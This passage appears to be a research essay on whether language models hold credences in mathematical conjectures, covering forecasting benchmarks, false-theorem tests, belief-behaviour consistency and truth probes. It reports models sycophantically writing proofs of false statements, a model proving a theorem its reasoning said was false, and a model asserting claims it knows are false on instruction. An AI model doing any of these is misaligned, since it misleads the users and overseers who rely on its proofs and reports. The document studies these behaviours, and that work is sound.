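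*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used a protocol that would fix most of these problems. Bloom, who runs a website on Paul Erdős's open problems, chose 65 of them for their interest and difficulty, which gave 68 conjectures. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and a program checked whether it had proved or refuted the exact Lean statement. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none. Asking each model for a probability before each attempt would turn this into a forecasting test with a definite outcome.

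Adamczewski and Bloom ran extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets. The model resolved one conjecture in six of six attempts, another in four of four, and two others in only one of three each. With repeated attempts under a fixed budget, researchers could compare a forecast about a single conjecture with how often the model resolves it, as in the training method of Finlay and colleagues.

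### A forecast of success is not a credence in the conjecture

Each probability in the 100-conjecture study is the model's estimate of its own chance of success, so the model could give 0.99 to a conjecture it had already refuted. The three conjectures that other researchers settled count as failures, whether they were proved or refuted, and so do the 75 that are still open.

Asking a model for separate probabilities of proving and refuting a conjecture would reveal more than asking only for the probability of doing either. Suppose the model gives 0.30 to proving the conjecture and 0.25 to refuting it. Its forecast of success is then 0.55, which by itself would allow any credence in the conjecture from 0 to 1. Given the two separate probabilities, a coherent credence must lie between 0.30 and 0.75.

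The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, one of the Erdős problems, can help check whether a model is reporting its credence that a conjecture is true or its forecast of settling it. The problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always differ in colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and Adamczewski and Bloom include a separate conjecture for each value. A model's credences in the three conjectures should sum to 1, but its forecasts of settling them need not, because a proof of any one settles all three. For example, a model that puts a low probability on making progress could give 0.02 to each.

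### How often are conjectures true?

Someone with no other information about a conjecture might start from the share of similar conjectures that are true. For OpenConjecture, Jenne and colleagues collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, then drew 200 at random, each from a different paper. GPT models tried to settle them in three rounds, with each later round covering only the conjectures still unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. If all of these are right, 44% of the settled conjectures are true.

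Other collections give different rates. In *MECA* (2026), an AI agent wrote 100 conjectures meant to be precise and self-contained, and a separate system tried to settle them.

| Collection | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved | True among settled | Possible range for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from recent preprints (proposed answers) | 55 | 70 | 75 | 44% | 28–65% |
| 100 written by an AI agent | 35 | 11 | 54 | 76% | 35–89% |
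| 68 from Erdős problems (all attempts) | 3 | 2 | 63 | 60% | 6–94% |

The last column gives the range for the share of true conjectures, from the case where every unresolved one is false to the case where every unresolved one is true. (For the Erdős problems, it takes into account that exactly one of the three colouring conjectures is true.) These ranges are wide, and the share among settled conjectures is a poor guide to the true share, because false conjectures may get settled sooner. As *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) points out, one example is enough to refute a general claim, but a proof has to cover every case. The rounds in OpenConjecture fit this pattern, with 49 counterexamples and 33 proofs in the first, 15 and 11 in the second, and 6 and 11 in the third. The share of true conjectures among those still open after all three rounds is probably higher than the 44% among settled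 ones.

Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their counts as rates of solved problems. A second copy of the same model reviewed each proposed answer and accepted 84%, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, and no experts checked the answers.

Many of the counterexamples, like the trivial group, also seem to refute only the wording of a conjecture, not its intended meaning. One was a graph with a single vertex, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". If 30 of the 70 refute only the wording, those 30 conjectures are still open as intended, and the possible range for the preprint sample widens from 28–65% to 28–80%.

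Faulty wording can also make a conjecture trivially true. One of the integer-sequence conjectures that Adamczewski tested is that a sequence matches another one shown in a published figure. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof took one step and cost $3. Forecasters should therefore see the exact statement that will decide the outcome and, ideally, give a separate probability for the intended conjecture.

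Models may be able to improve on a base rate. A GPT model had scored how likely each OpenConjecture problem was to be solved soon. The average score was 0.34 for conjectures with a proposed proof and 0.26 for unresolved ones, and the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. Like the forecasts in geometric analysis, these scores concern whether a conjecture gets solved rather than whether it is true.

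### Recording a credence before anyone knows the answer

To test a model's credence in truth directly, researchers could ask it how likely each of many open conjectures is to be true, record the dated answers, and score them as mathematicians or AI systems settle the conjectures. Nobody seems to have published such a record for the results of 2026, although someone may have kept one privately. The forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues collected come closest, but they are about success rather than truth. Maynard's figure for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a person and concerned a proof that already existed.

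Testing a model's forecasts on conjectures that have since been settled can mislead, because those conjectures are not a random sample. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 to each of 100 conjectures, and 70 of them are true. Within a year, solvers refute 15 of the 30 false ones and prove 7 of the 70 true ones. Only 7 of the 22 settled conjectures, or 32%, are true, so the model looks badly overconfident on them even though it is perfectly calibrated over the whole list.

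One remedy is to ask a second question, "If someone settles this conjecture by the end of next year, will it turn out to be true?" The right probability in the example is 0.32, and the settled conjectures are the right ones to score it on. But this conditional forecast can differ greatly from the credence in the conjecture itself. Another remedy is to use claims that a planned computation will decide either way, such as the claim that a certain large untested number is prime. Every claim then gets an outcome, though such claims are more like claims about the far digits of π than like a typical conjecture.

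The test would also need many outcomes. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.70 to each of 25 unrelated claims, the share that turns out true will still often differ from 70% by up to 18 percentage points. With 100 claims the margin is about 9 points, and it is wider if the conjectures are related.

### The exponent that many researchers expected to be 2

The method taught in school for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers) takes about n³ arithmetic operations. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the result has n² entries. Volker Strassen found a method with exponent 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 the best known exponent was about 2.371.

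Many researchers expected ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, to be 2, partly for aesthetic reasons. The computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine, "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful" (*Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal*, 2021). Strassen disagreed, and repeatedly said no when a colleague asked him whether 2 was achievable. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that ω is 9/4, and OpenAI published a Lean proof of the lower bound.

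A forecast about ω would have tested different things depending on its date. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* gives the sequence of events.

| Date of the forecast | What was public | What a correct forecast would show |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 October 2026 | ω is between 2 and about 2.371 | Judgement, or luck, against a common expert view |
| 2 October to 23 November | ω is at most 9/4, and the new method can't go lower | The ability to use a strong hint |
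| From 24 November | ω is 9/4 | Possibly only that the model had read the answer |

The example also shows that experts' opinions about whether a conjecture is true can differ from their opinions about whether it will soon be settled. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the value 9/4 than by the prospect of proving any value above 2. A person could reasonably have given "ω is above 2" a high credence and "someone will prove it in 2026" a very low one.

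A dated question also needs a rule for deciding its outcome. Kasanmascheff mentions a competing claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that ω is 2, and Xataka reports that OpenAI withdrew three other papers in October because of a sign error. A rule that accepts any announcement could therefore give contradictory outcomes. Requiring a Lean proof is safer, but the rule has to specify exactly what must be proved. The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains that the Lean proof of the lower bound covers calculations without division, while the paper's theorem also allows division.

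### Is the number the model's own assessment?

Suppose that in early September 2026 a model had given a probability of 0.75 to "ω is 2". It might have weighed the known methods and their limits, or it might have summarised what researchers had written. In the second case the 0.75 could still be a credence, because expert opinion is evidence, and most people who believed that ω was 2 had relied on it. But we would learn little from it about the model's mathematical judgement, and forecasts made this way would be wrong whenever the experts were.

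Experts were also wrong in 2026 about Erdős's conjecture that n points in the plane can have only slightly more than n pairs exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says this was widely believed for decades before its model disproved it. Such cases make news because they are surprising, so news coverage exaggerates how often experts are wrong. Of the five Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra settled, three turned out as conjectured.

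The simplest check is to ask the model, in separate conversations, how likely a claim is to be true and what probability specialists would give it. If the two answers are always the same, the model shows no sign of a separate opinion. If they differ, the researcher can check which was closer to the outcome on the claims where they differ most. If the model's own estimates were closer on those claims, it has added something to its summary of expert opinion.

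Researchers could also test how a model's forecast changes with new evidence. They could tell a model trained before October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4 and that the new method can't go lower. Its training text contains no expert reaction to this news, so a sensible change in its forecast would have to come from weighing the mathematics. In a separate conversation, they could give the model only an invented poll in which most specialists now doubt that ω is 2. Comparing the two changes would show whether the model responds to mathematical evidence or mainly to reported opinion.

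Researchers can also use conjectures that nobody has published an opinion on. Adamczewski found that 47% of the integer-sequence conjectures come from encyclopedia entries with no links or references. The word "conjecture" still suggests that somebody believes the claim, so the prompt should leave it out and present either the claim or its negation at random. If a model tends to favor whichever version it is shown, the presentation is influencing its forecasts.

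### Keeping the answer out

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tests forecasts only on prediction-market questions whose outcomes came after the models' training. The same rule works for conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom knew of no proof of any of their 68 conjectures in August 2026, so a model whose training data end earlier can't have learned one. For later models, they suggest dropping every conjecture settled before the training data end and comparing all models on the rest.

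A training cutoff doesn't keep a model from seeing later solutions if it can search the web. In OpenConjecture, nine of the proposed proofs concerned conjectures that a revised or later preprint had already settled, and the first-round model could find such papers online. In three of the nine cases, it also gave an independent argument. Adamczewski and Bloom cut off network access and supplied a library of mathematics papers dated up to 2022, which lets a model consult the literature without finding a solution published later.

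The choice of questions can leak information as well. Someone who asks an old model about ω today probably picked the question because the answer was surprising. A test of such questions would favour any model that habitually doubts famous conjectures. To avoid this, researchers should fix the list of questions before the outcomes are known, as Adamczewski and Bloom did, and report every question on it.

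A test on past results would be quicker, since researchers could test a model whose training ended in 2025 on every open problem settled in 2026. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) has a table of open problems reportedly settled with AI, each marked as proved or disproved, which could supply some of the outcomes. According to the paper, the table is not a definitive count of solved problems, so a researcher would have to check each entry. The table leaves out problems that stayed open, so the model should forecast whether each conjecture would turn out true if someone settled it in 2026.

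## Does anything else in the model back up the number it states?

When a model prints 0.75 for a conjecture, the number might reflect a lasting assessment, or it might be text unconnected to anything else the model does. A person who is 75% sure of a conjecture tends to look for a proof before a counterexample, and accepts some bets on it but not others. If the model's 0.75 is a credence, it should fit the model's other behaviour too. Researchers may also be able to find a matching state in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute.

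Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for judging how belief-like a pattern inside a model is. One way to get honest probabilities from people is to pay them according to the Brier score, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal pattern that marks sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence.

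| Standard | What it requires | Mathematical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The pattern is mostly right where the model should know the answer | "75 is bigger than 50" gets a high value |
| Coherence | The values respect logic and probability, and survive rewording | If "Seven is larger than two" gets a high value, so does "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the pattern works in every subject | A method that works for the sizes of numbers also works for the locations of cities |
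| Use | The model relies on the pattern to produce its output | If researchers make "75 is bigger than 50" look false inside the model, it recommends a $75 record player as cheaper than a $50 one |

Accuracy can be tested only on settled questions. A researcher has to start with claims that the model surely gets right, just as someone interpreting an unknown language starts with whether there are chairs in the room, not with monetary policy. The test therefore excludes open conjectures, although a mathematician would most like to ask about those. Uniformity is meant to fill this gap. If the same method works for arithmetic, geometry and algebra, that is some reason to trust it on a conjecture.

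Researchers can test accuracy and coherence using only a model's answers, as the calibration and rewording experiments did. But a program that prints a memorised success rate can be calibrated, and one that always prints 0.5 passes the negation test. To test use, researchers have to look at what the model does with a claim, and to test uniformity they have to examine its activations.

### Asking for a proof of a false theorem

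A mathematician who gives a claim a credence of 0.05 will normally object if someone asks her to prove it. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested whether language models object too. The researchers collected more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had GPT-5 mini use the solutions to turn each problem into a plausible but false statement. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then checked and refined the statements, which left 504 problems.

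One original problem is to find all functions f from the integers ≥ 10¹⁰⁰ to the integers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y), where c is a fixed positive integer. The only solution is the function that is 0 everywhere. The altered problem is to prove that a nonzero solution exists.

Petrov and colleagues sorted the responses into four categories. An "ideal" response disproves the statement and recovers the original theorem. A "corrected" one recovers the theorem without disproving the false version, and a "detected" one only recognises that the statement is false. A "sycophantic" response misses the error and offers a proof. They chose the category by a vote across three runs of GPT-5 mini, which matched human labels 95% of the time.

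The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses, so lower is better. The last two columns cover only the 321 problems that originally asked for a proof, split by whether the model could solve the original version.

| Model | All problems | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0 | 21.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5 | 33.3 | 56.4 |
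| Grok 4 Fast | 40.0 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Grok 4 | 43.4 | 41.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 46.6 | 37.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6 | 43.8 | 67.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 47.1 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1 | 55.6 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.2 | 57.3 | 70.9 |

A harder version uses research mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, and its BrokenArXiv test of 87 false statements. The researchers took results from the abstracts of papers posted between February and April 2026 and altered them, for example by reversing an implication or restating a conjecture that the paper disproves. Each altered statement is false if the paper is right. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or says it can't prove it. Another language model judges the responses, a fairly easy task because it only has to decide whether the response claims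 to prove the statement.

In the next table, higher is better. The last column shows how often the same models answered research questions that also came from recent abstracts and have a definite answer.

| Model | False statements handled correctly (%) | Research questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 14.2 | 59.8 |
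| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7 | 56.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 9.2 | 45.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 58.0 |

These scores date from spring 2026 and don't cover later models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally good at answering research questions, but GPT-5.4 handled more than twice as many false statements correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 answered more research questions than Kimi K2.6 but did much worse on the false statements. Mathematical ability therefore can't fully explain how well a model handles false statements.

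### Does the model believe what it has "proved"?

A model that writes a fluent proof of a false statement may believe the statement. It may also have done what the user asked without considering whether the statement is true, or have judged it false and written the proof anyway. It would be right to attribute a high credence in the statement to the model only in the first case.

The results for solved and unsolved problems suggest that false beliefs explain some of the failures. GPT-5 offered false proofs for 47.7% of the altered statements when it couldn't solve the original problem, and for 21.5% when it could. But solving the original in one conversation doesn't mean the model had the solution available in another. In the function problem, a search for all solutions will show that only the zero function works, but someone told to construct a nonzero function may never try that derivation.

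Petrov and colleagues also told the models to check each statement before trying to prove it. This lowered DeepSeek V3.1's rate by 34.1 percentage points, to about 36%, mostly because the model corrected the problem without saying so and solved the intended one. DeepSeek could evidently find many of the errors when it looked for them. The experiment can't show whether it had simply been complying before, or whether the instruction led to extra working that changed its credence.

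Models may go along with a false theorem for reasons other than deference to the user. In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself, and the rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 points. Models also tend to answer flawed questions that don't state a theorem. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* reports on 99 problems with contradictions or missing assumptions. No model flagged even half of them, and additional computation helped models solve valid problems but not recognise flawed ones.

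There is some evidence that models assert claims they reject. On a Lean users' forum, GasStationManager and Taucher (2025) discussed a passage from a developer's safety report in which a Claude model, asked by a user to prove a theorem, wrote in its reasoning that it believed the theorem was false. Outside mathematics, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false more often than other recent Claude models do. This report can't be used to show that the model has a belief, because the word "knows" already assumes that it does.

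A better test would be to ask the same model directly whether the statement is true. Petrov and colleagues didn't do this, and nobody seems to have published such a test for false theorems. Researchers could ask for a probability twice, once in a separate conversation that doesn't mention a proof and once after the model has written its proof. The invented numbers below show how the answers might differ.

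| Probability in a separate conversation | Probability after the proof | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | The model already had a false belief |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | Writing the proof led to a false belief |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | The model wrote a proof of something it did not believe |

As in a test of coherence, the model would need a similar amount of working in both conversations.

Selecting responses by stated confidence did little to reduce false proofs in the experiment that recorded it. Petrov and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each problem from two Qwen models and kept either the most or the least confident one. The best result came from keeping the least confident response, which lowered Qwen3-235B's rate of false proofs by 6.4 points. However, the models were rating their confidence in the response, not the theorem. A model that writes "this statement is false" and one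 that writes a false proof can both be 95% confident in their responses, although their credences in the statement should be far apart.

A false proof is also limited evidence of belief, because models write flawed proofs even when nobody has planted an error. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports an audit of eight AI-written proofs. Each relied on a key premise that it did not support. One presented a false claim as a fundamental result of the field, and others applied real theorems outside the conditions in which they hold. An automated check caught the problem in only four of the eight. If models introduce such premises whenever they get stuck, a premise's appearance in a proof is little evidence of how strongly they believe it.

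### "The theorem is true, but I don't believe it"

If a model writes a proof of a theorem and then gives the theorem a probability of 0.10, its output is close to the sentence "the theorem is true, but I don't believe it". The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that such sentences are absurd to assert even though they can be true, since everyone fails to believe some truths. The usual explanation is that speakers present themselves as believing what they assert, and the rest of the sentence then denies that belief.

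*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognise this absurdity, using 200 everyday statements and no mathematics. In a typical case, a fictional speaker called Robin says that the side gate is closed but that she doesn't believe it, and the model judges whether this makes sense. Overall, the 12 models accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do.

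The models responded to more than the wording. In another version, Robin reads the statement aloud from a worksheet and then says she doesn't believe it, which is sensible. For models with reasoning switched on, this change raised acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

But the models' judgements about speakers were inconsistent. Suppose Robin has evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, yet believes that it isn't. Most models judged that she would call the skywalk unsafe and would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it". Yet when Zheng and colleagues gave many of the same models that sentence and asked what situation Robin might be in, the models accepted this situation as possible. Reasoning made such inconsistencies more common. In their written reasoning, the models often appealed to a known rule about Moore's paradox,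 and some usually named Moore.

The models therefore seem to have learned that certain sentences are odd. This is different from making their own assertions match their beliefs, which Zheng and colleagues did not test. Still, the worksheet suggests another way to understand a false proof. A prompt that begins "Prove that" looks like an exercise, and a model may produce the expected text much as Robin reads out her line. Such a proof wouldn't be an assertion, and it wouldn't be evidence about the model's credence in the theorem.

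### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested more directly whether a model's answers and decisions reflect a single credence. They used 500 cases in each of three areas, none of them mathematical. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher result.

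Each model responded to 16 separate prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a rating. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, and many specified the odds of a bet or the cost of a mistake. Suppose a bet wins r points if the event occurs and loses one point if it doesn't. Someone with credence p in the event should accept if

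pr − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/(r + 1).

Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, so the bets are worth accepting above credences of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%, respectively. A model with a credence of 15% should accept the bets that win 9 or 19 points and refuse those that win 2 or 4.

The analysis assumes that every case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's credence, and that the 16 answers are related only through z. For each decision, the probability of a "yes" depends on z as follows:

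log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z, with β > 0.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The ratio of α to β determines the credence at which "yes" becomes more likely than "no", and β determines how sharp the change is. Suppose this threshold is 0.10 and z is 0.15. If β is 1, the model says "yes" about 61% of the time, but if β is 5, it does so about 91% of the time.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each decision from some of the cases. For a new case, they inferred z from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. They measured success with a concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values and is 0.5 for random guesses. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, as expected if a single credence connected the answers.

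They then predicted each of the other 15 answers from the model's stated probability alone, and compared this with a prediction based on all the remaining answers:

share recovered = (index from the stated probability − 0.5) / (index from all other answers − 0.5).

For example, if the two indices were 0.87 and 0.90, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or 92.5%. The share was above 90% for the best models, so outside mathematics, a strong model's stated number is closely connected to its decisions. Weaker models' numbers were less informative, and these models often needed a higher probability to take a bet than to make the same decision when it was described as a threshold.

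This is good evidence that the stated number is connected to the model's other answers, but it doesn't meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. A model might work out each of its 16 answers separately from the patient's age and test results, without any internal state representing the probability of disease. The hidden number would still predict the answers well. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

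The assumption of a single hidden number is also harder to satisfy in mathematics, where two runs of the same model can end with very different credences in a claim. Smolin and Wilder observed a milder form of this when they sampled five pieces of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers about a case was due to which piece of reasoning came before the question.

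A mathematical version should therefore set out the working first, then ask every question about that same working. Given a conjecture and two pages of partial results, the model could state a probability, accept or refuse bets, choose whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and say whether it would use the conjecture as a step in another argument. If it states 0.90 but looks for a counterexample and refuses bets that would be favourable at that probability, the 0.90 is a poor guide to its behaviour.

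### Reading truth from activations

Uniformity concerns what happens inside the model, and researchers usually investigate it with probes. To train a truth probe, a researcher collects sentences known to be true or false and runs each one through the language model. She records the activation at the last token in a chosen layer, which is a list h of several thousand numbers. A fitting program then searches for weights w and a constant b that make

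σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. Here w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The researcher then tries the probe on new sentences. It receives only the activations and never the text, so Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to judging from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

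Azaria and Mitchell trained probes of this general kind in 2023 and got high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the sentences in that study contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

A probe could fail in this way if, for example, it detected whether the number and the property in a sentence belong together rather than whether the sentence is true.

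| Sentence | Do "7" or "9" and "prime" belong together? | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 is prime | Yes | Yes |
| 9 is prime | No | No |
| 7 is not prime | Yes | No |
| 9 is not prime | No | Yes |

The probe is right on every sentence without "not" and wrong on every negated one, so its accuracy over all four is 50%. Researchers can add negations to the training set, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. For example, most true mathematical sentences in a training set are also easy to look up, and a probe that detects what is easy to look up would be useless for a new theorem.

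Burns and colleagues avoided labels. They searched for a pattern whose values for a sentence and its negation were consistent, but this method was also fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that many things besides truth are consistent in this way, including what most people in some group believe. Clock arithmetic is a mathematical example, since "10 + 4 = 2" is correct on a twelve-hour clock. A probe that tracked clock arithmetic would give every equation and its negation opposite values, as coherence requires, and would still be wrong about ordinary sums.

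The evidence on uniformity is weak but unfavourable. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction in the activations that separates true from false seemed to differ between plain and negated statements about the locations of cities. If one direction doesn't cover both, a probe trained on arithmetic may not work on topology. But probes for compound sentences such as "A and B" work better in later layers, so a method that chooses the layer to suit the sentence could be uniform even though a single probe isn't.

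In a related study, *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) tested whether probes on Gemma 3 4B, a small model, could tell coherent statements from others, including contradictions, paradoxes and open conceptual puzzles. Lee wrote 85 prompts based on 17 logical and philosophical cases, such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, or the sentence "This sentence is false". Each case came with a similar statement that made sense. Lee kept all versions of each case together in either the training or the test data, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognising a reworded case from training.

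Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two groups, was 0.50 at the model's input and rose to 0.79 at layer 18. Classifiers that used only the words, the letters or the length of the text reached at most 0.54. The activations therefore contained some information about coherence that these surface features didn't capture. The model labelled 58 of the 85 prompts as paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 sensible ones, so the activations may have reflected how odd a statement seemed in general. Lee also warns that every coherent example was a control sentence, so the probe might have detected control sentences instead of coherence.

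False mathematical statements rarely look odd. Someone who can't factor 1,001 sees nothing strange in "1,001 is prime", although it contradicts the axioms of arithmetic as surely as a square circle contradicts the definitions of the shapes. A probe that detects obvious contradictions would miss such a statement unless the model had already done enough calculation to refute it. A probe applied after the model has written out its working may detect only that the text asserts the statement, not that the model accepts it.

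### Why a truth probe doesn't measure confidence

Even a probe that perfectly separated true theorems from false ones might not show how confident the model is. The probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, but that number depends on how the researcher fitted the probe. In the table's invented example, doubling w and b doubles the score w · h + b for every claim.

| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
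| Original score | 0.85 | −0.40 |
| Original probability | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Probability after doubling | 0.85 | 0.31 |

Both versions of the probe classify A as true and B as false, and both rank every set of claims in the same order. They have the same accuracy and AUROC, but by one the model is 70% sure of A, and by the other 85%. If the training claims are easy enough for the probe to separate completely, larger weights always improve the fit and push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Researchers usually prevent this by penalising large weights, as Lee did, so the size of the penalty helps determine whether the probe gives A a probability of 0.70 or 0.85.

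One could set the probe's scale by calibrating it on harder claims with known answers. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest including claims that the model has no basis for judging, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A mathematical example is whether a far digit of π is even, where a good probe should give about 0.5. But calibration fits the probe's output to how often claims are true, which may differ from the model's own confidence. Suppose a model bets on a group of claims as if each were 95% likely, but only 60% of them are true. A calibrated probe would give 0.60 for these claims, while a probe that measured the model's credence should give 0.95.

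A measure of credence has to take its scale from the model's behaviour. A researcher could infer z from a model's decisions about mathematical claims, as Smolin and Wilder did for patients and games, and train a probe to predict z instead of truth. She could then change the activations to test whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Marks and Tegmark made true statements look false inside a model, and false ones true, to see whether its probabilities for the answers "True" and "False" changed. To show degrees of belief, the change would have to be gradual. If the researcher lowered the probe's reading for a conjecture from 0.95 to 0.60, the model should state a lower probability, refuse bets that need a credence of 0.80, and still accept those that need only 0.50.

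## What is being claimed when a credence is attributed to a model?

Suppose a model says that a theorem T is 70% likely to be true. When users ask for a verdict in 100 separate conversations, it answers "true" in 95 of them. When someone asks for a proof that T is false, it writes a flawed one. Researchers could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the model has a credence of 0.70 in T, because people use "has a credence" in at least five ways.

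| Reading | "It gives T 70%" is true if | It is false if |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | The model has an inner state of confidence in T, of strength 0.70, that helps to cause its behaviour | The state has another strength, or there is no such state |
| Behavioural | The model chooses as an agent would that gives T a probability of 0.70 and maximises expected value | Its choices fit another probability, or fit none |
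| Interpretive | A credence of 0.70, together with other beliefs and goals, makes the best sense of everything the model does | Another credence, or an explanation without beliefs, does better |
| Role-play | The character that the model is playing is 70% sure of T | The character has another opinion of T, or none |
| Instrumental | A specified procedure returns 0.70 for T | The procedure returns another number |

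### Do researchers mean it literally?

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers attribute a credence to a model, they usually mean literally that the model has that degree of belief. Attributions of credence look like statements of fact, and researchers support them with measurements, which would make little sense if they thought there was nothing to measure. Keeling and Street also reject two ways of translating the attributions into claims that don't mention mental states.

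In the first translation, "the model has a credence of 0.70 in T" is short for a statement about next-token probabilities. This works for credences in claims about text, such as "the next word is 'Paris'", but researchers also attribute credences in claims about other things, such as T, which is about mathematics.

The second, instrumental reading treats the number as a useful signal that engineers can calibrate, whether or not it reflects a credence. Keeling and Street reply that this reading doesn't fit the researchers' stated aim of building honest models, since honesty includes being accurate about one's own internal state. Researchers who worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person must think that a calibrated number can still fail to report the model's confidence.

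This is good evidence about the research that Keeling and Street cite, but they allow for exceptions. Some researchers now explicitly mean something weaker. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, use "belief" as shorthand for what truth probes show and how a model behaves when someone challenges a statement or asks it to reason from one. An engineer who uses a confidence score just to decide which answers to accept also needs only the instrumental claim.

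On the literal reading, as Keeling and Street understand it, a model's credence would be the same kind of state as a person's and play the same causal role, but in a computer instead of a brain. This reading assumes that a state's function, rather than its material, makes it a credence. One can accept this about credences without accepting it about feelings, so the literal reading doesn't require consciousness. But if models have no such states, every literal attribution of a credence to them is false, even if the attributed probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

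### Confidence or patterns in text?

Keeling and Street don't treat a model's reports of its own confidence as evidence that it has degrees of confidence, because models learn to imitate people who make such reports. They instead consider an argument from the best explanation. A language model can move through a simulated environment using text commands and then describe the layout. Perhaps the best explanation is that it has degrees of confidence about where things are, but it may instead have learned statistical patterns in language that are enough for the task.

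The same two explanations apply to the chord problem. A model might answer 16,796 because it is confident of a derivation, or because texts about non-crossing chords often mention the Catalan numbers. The second explanation is less plausible when a model proves a theorem whose proof appears in no text. Even so, proving new theorems shows at most that a model represents mathematical facts. To support the claim that it also has degrees of confidence, a researcher would need to find behaviour that depends on those degrees, such as checking a lemma it doubts before one it is confident in.

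In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that models represent the world. Two of the challenges they answer are versions of the rival explanation. According to the "stochastic parrots" argument, training rewards only the prediction of words, so models only reproduce patterns. They reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict words, since some grasp of physics would help a system continue a physics textbook. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about evolution, which selects for reproduction but has produced people who track the truth in some areas.

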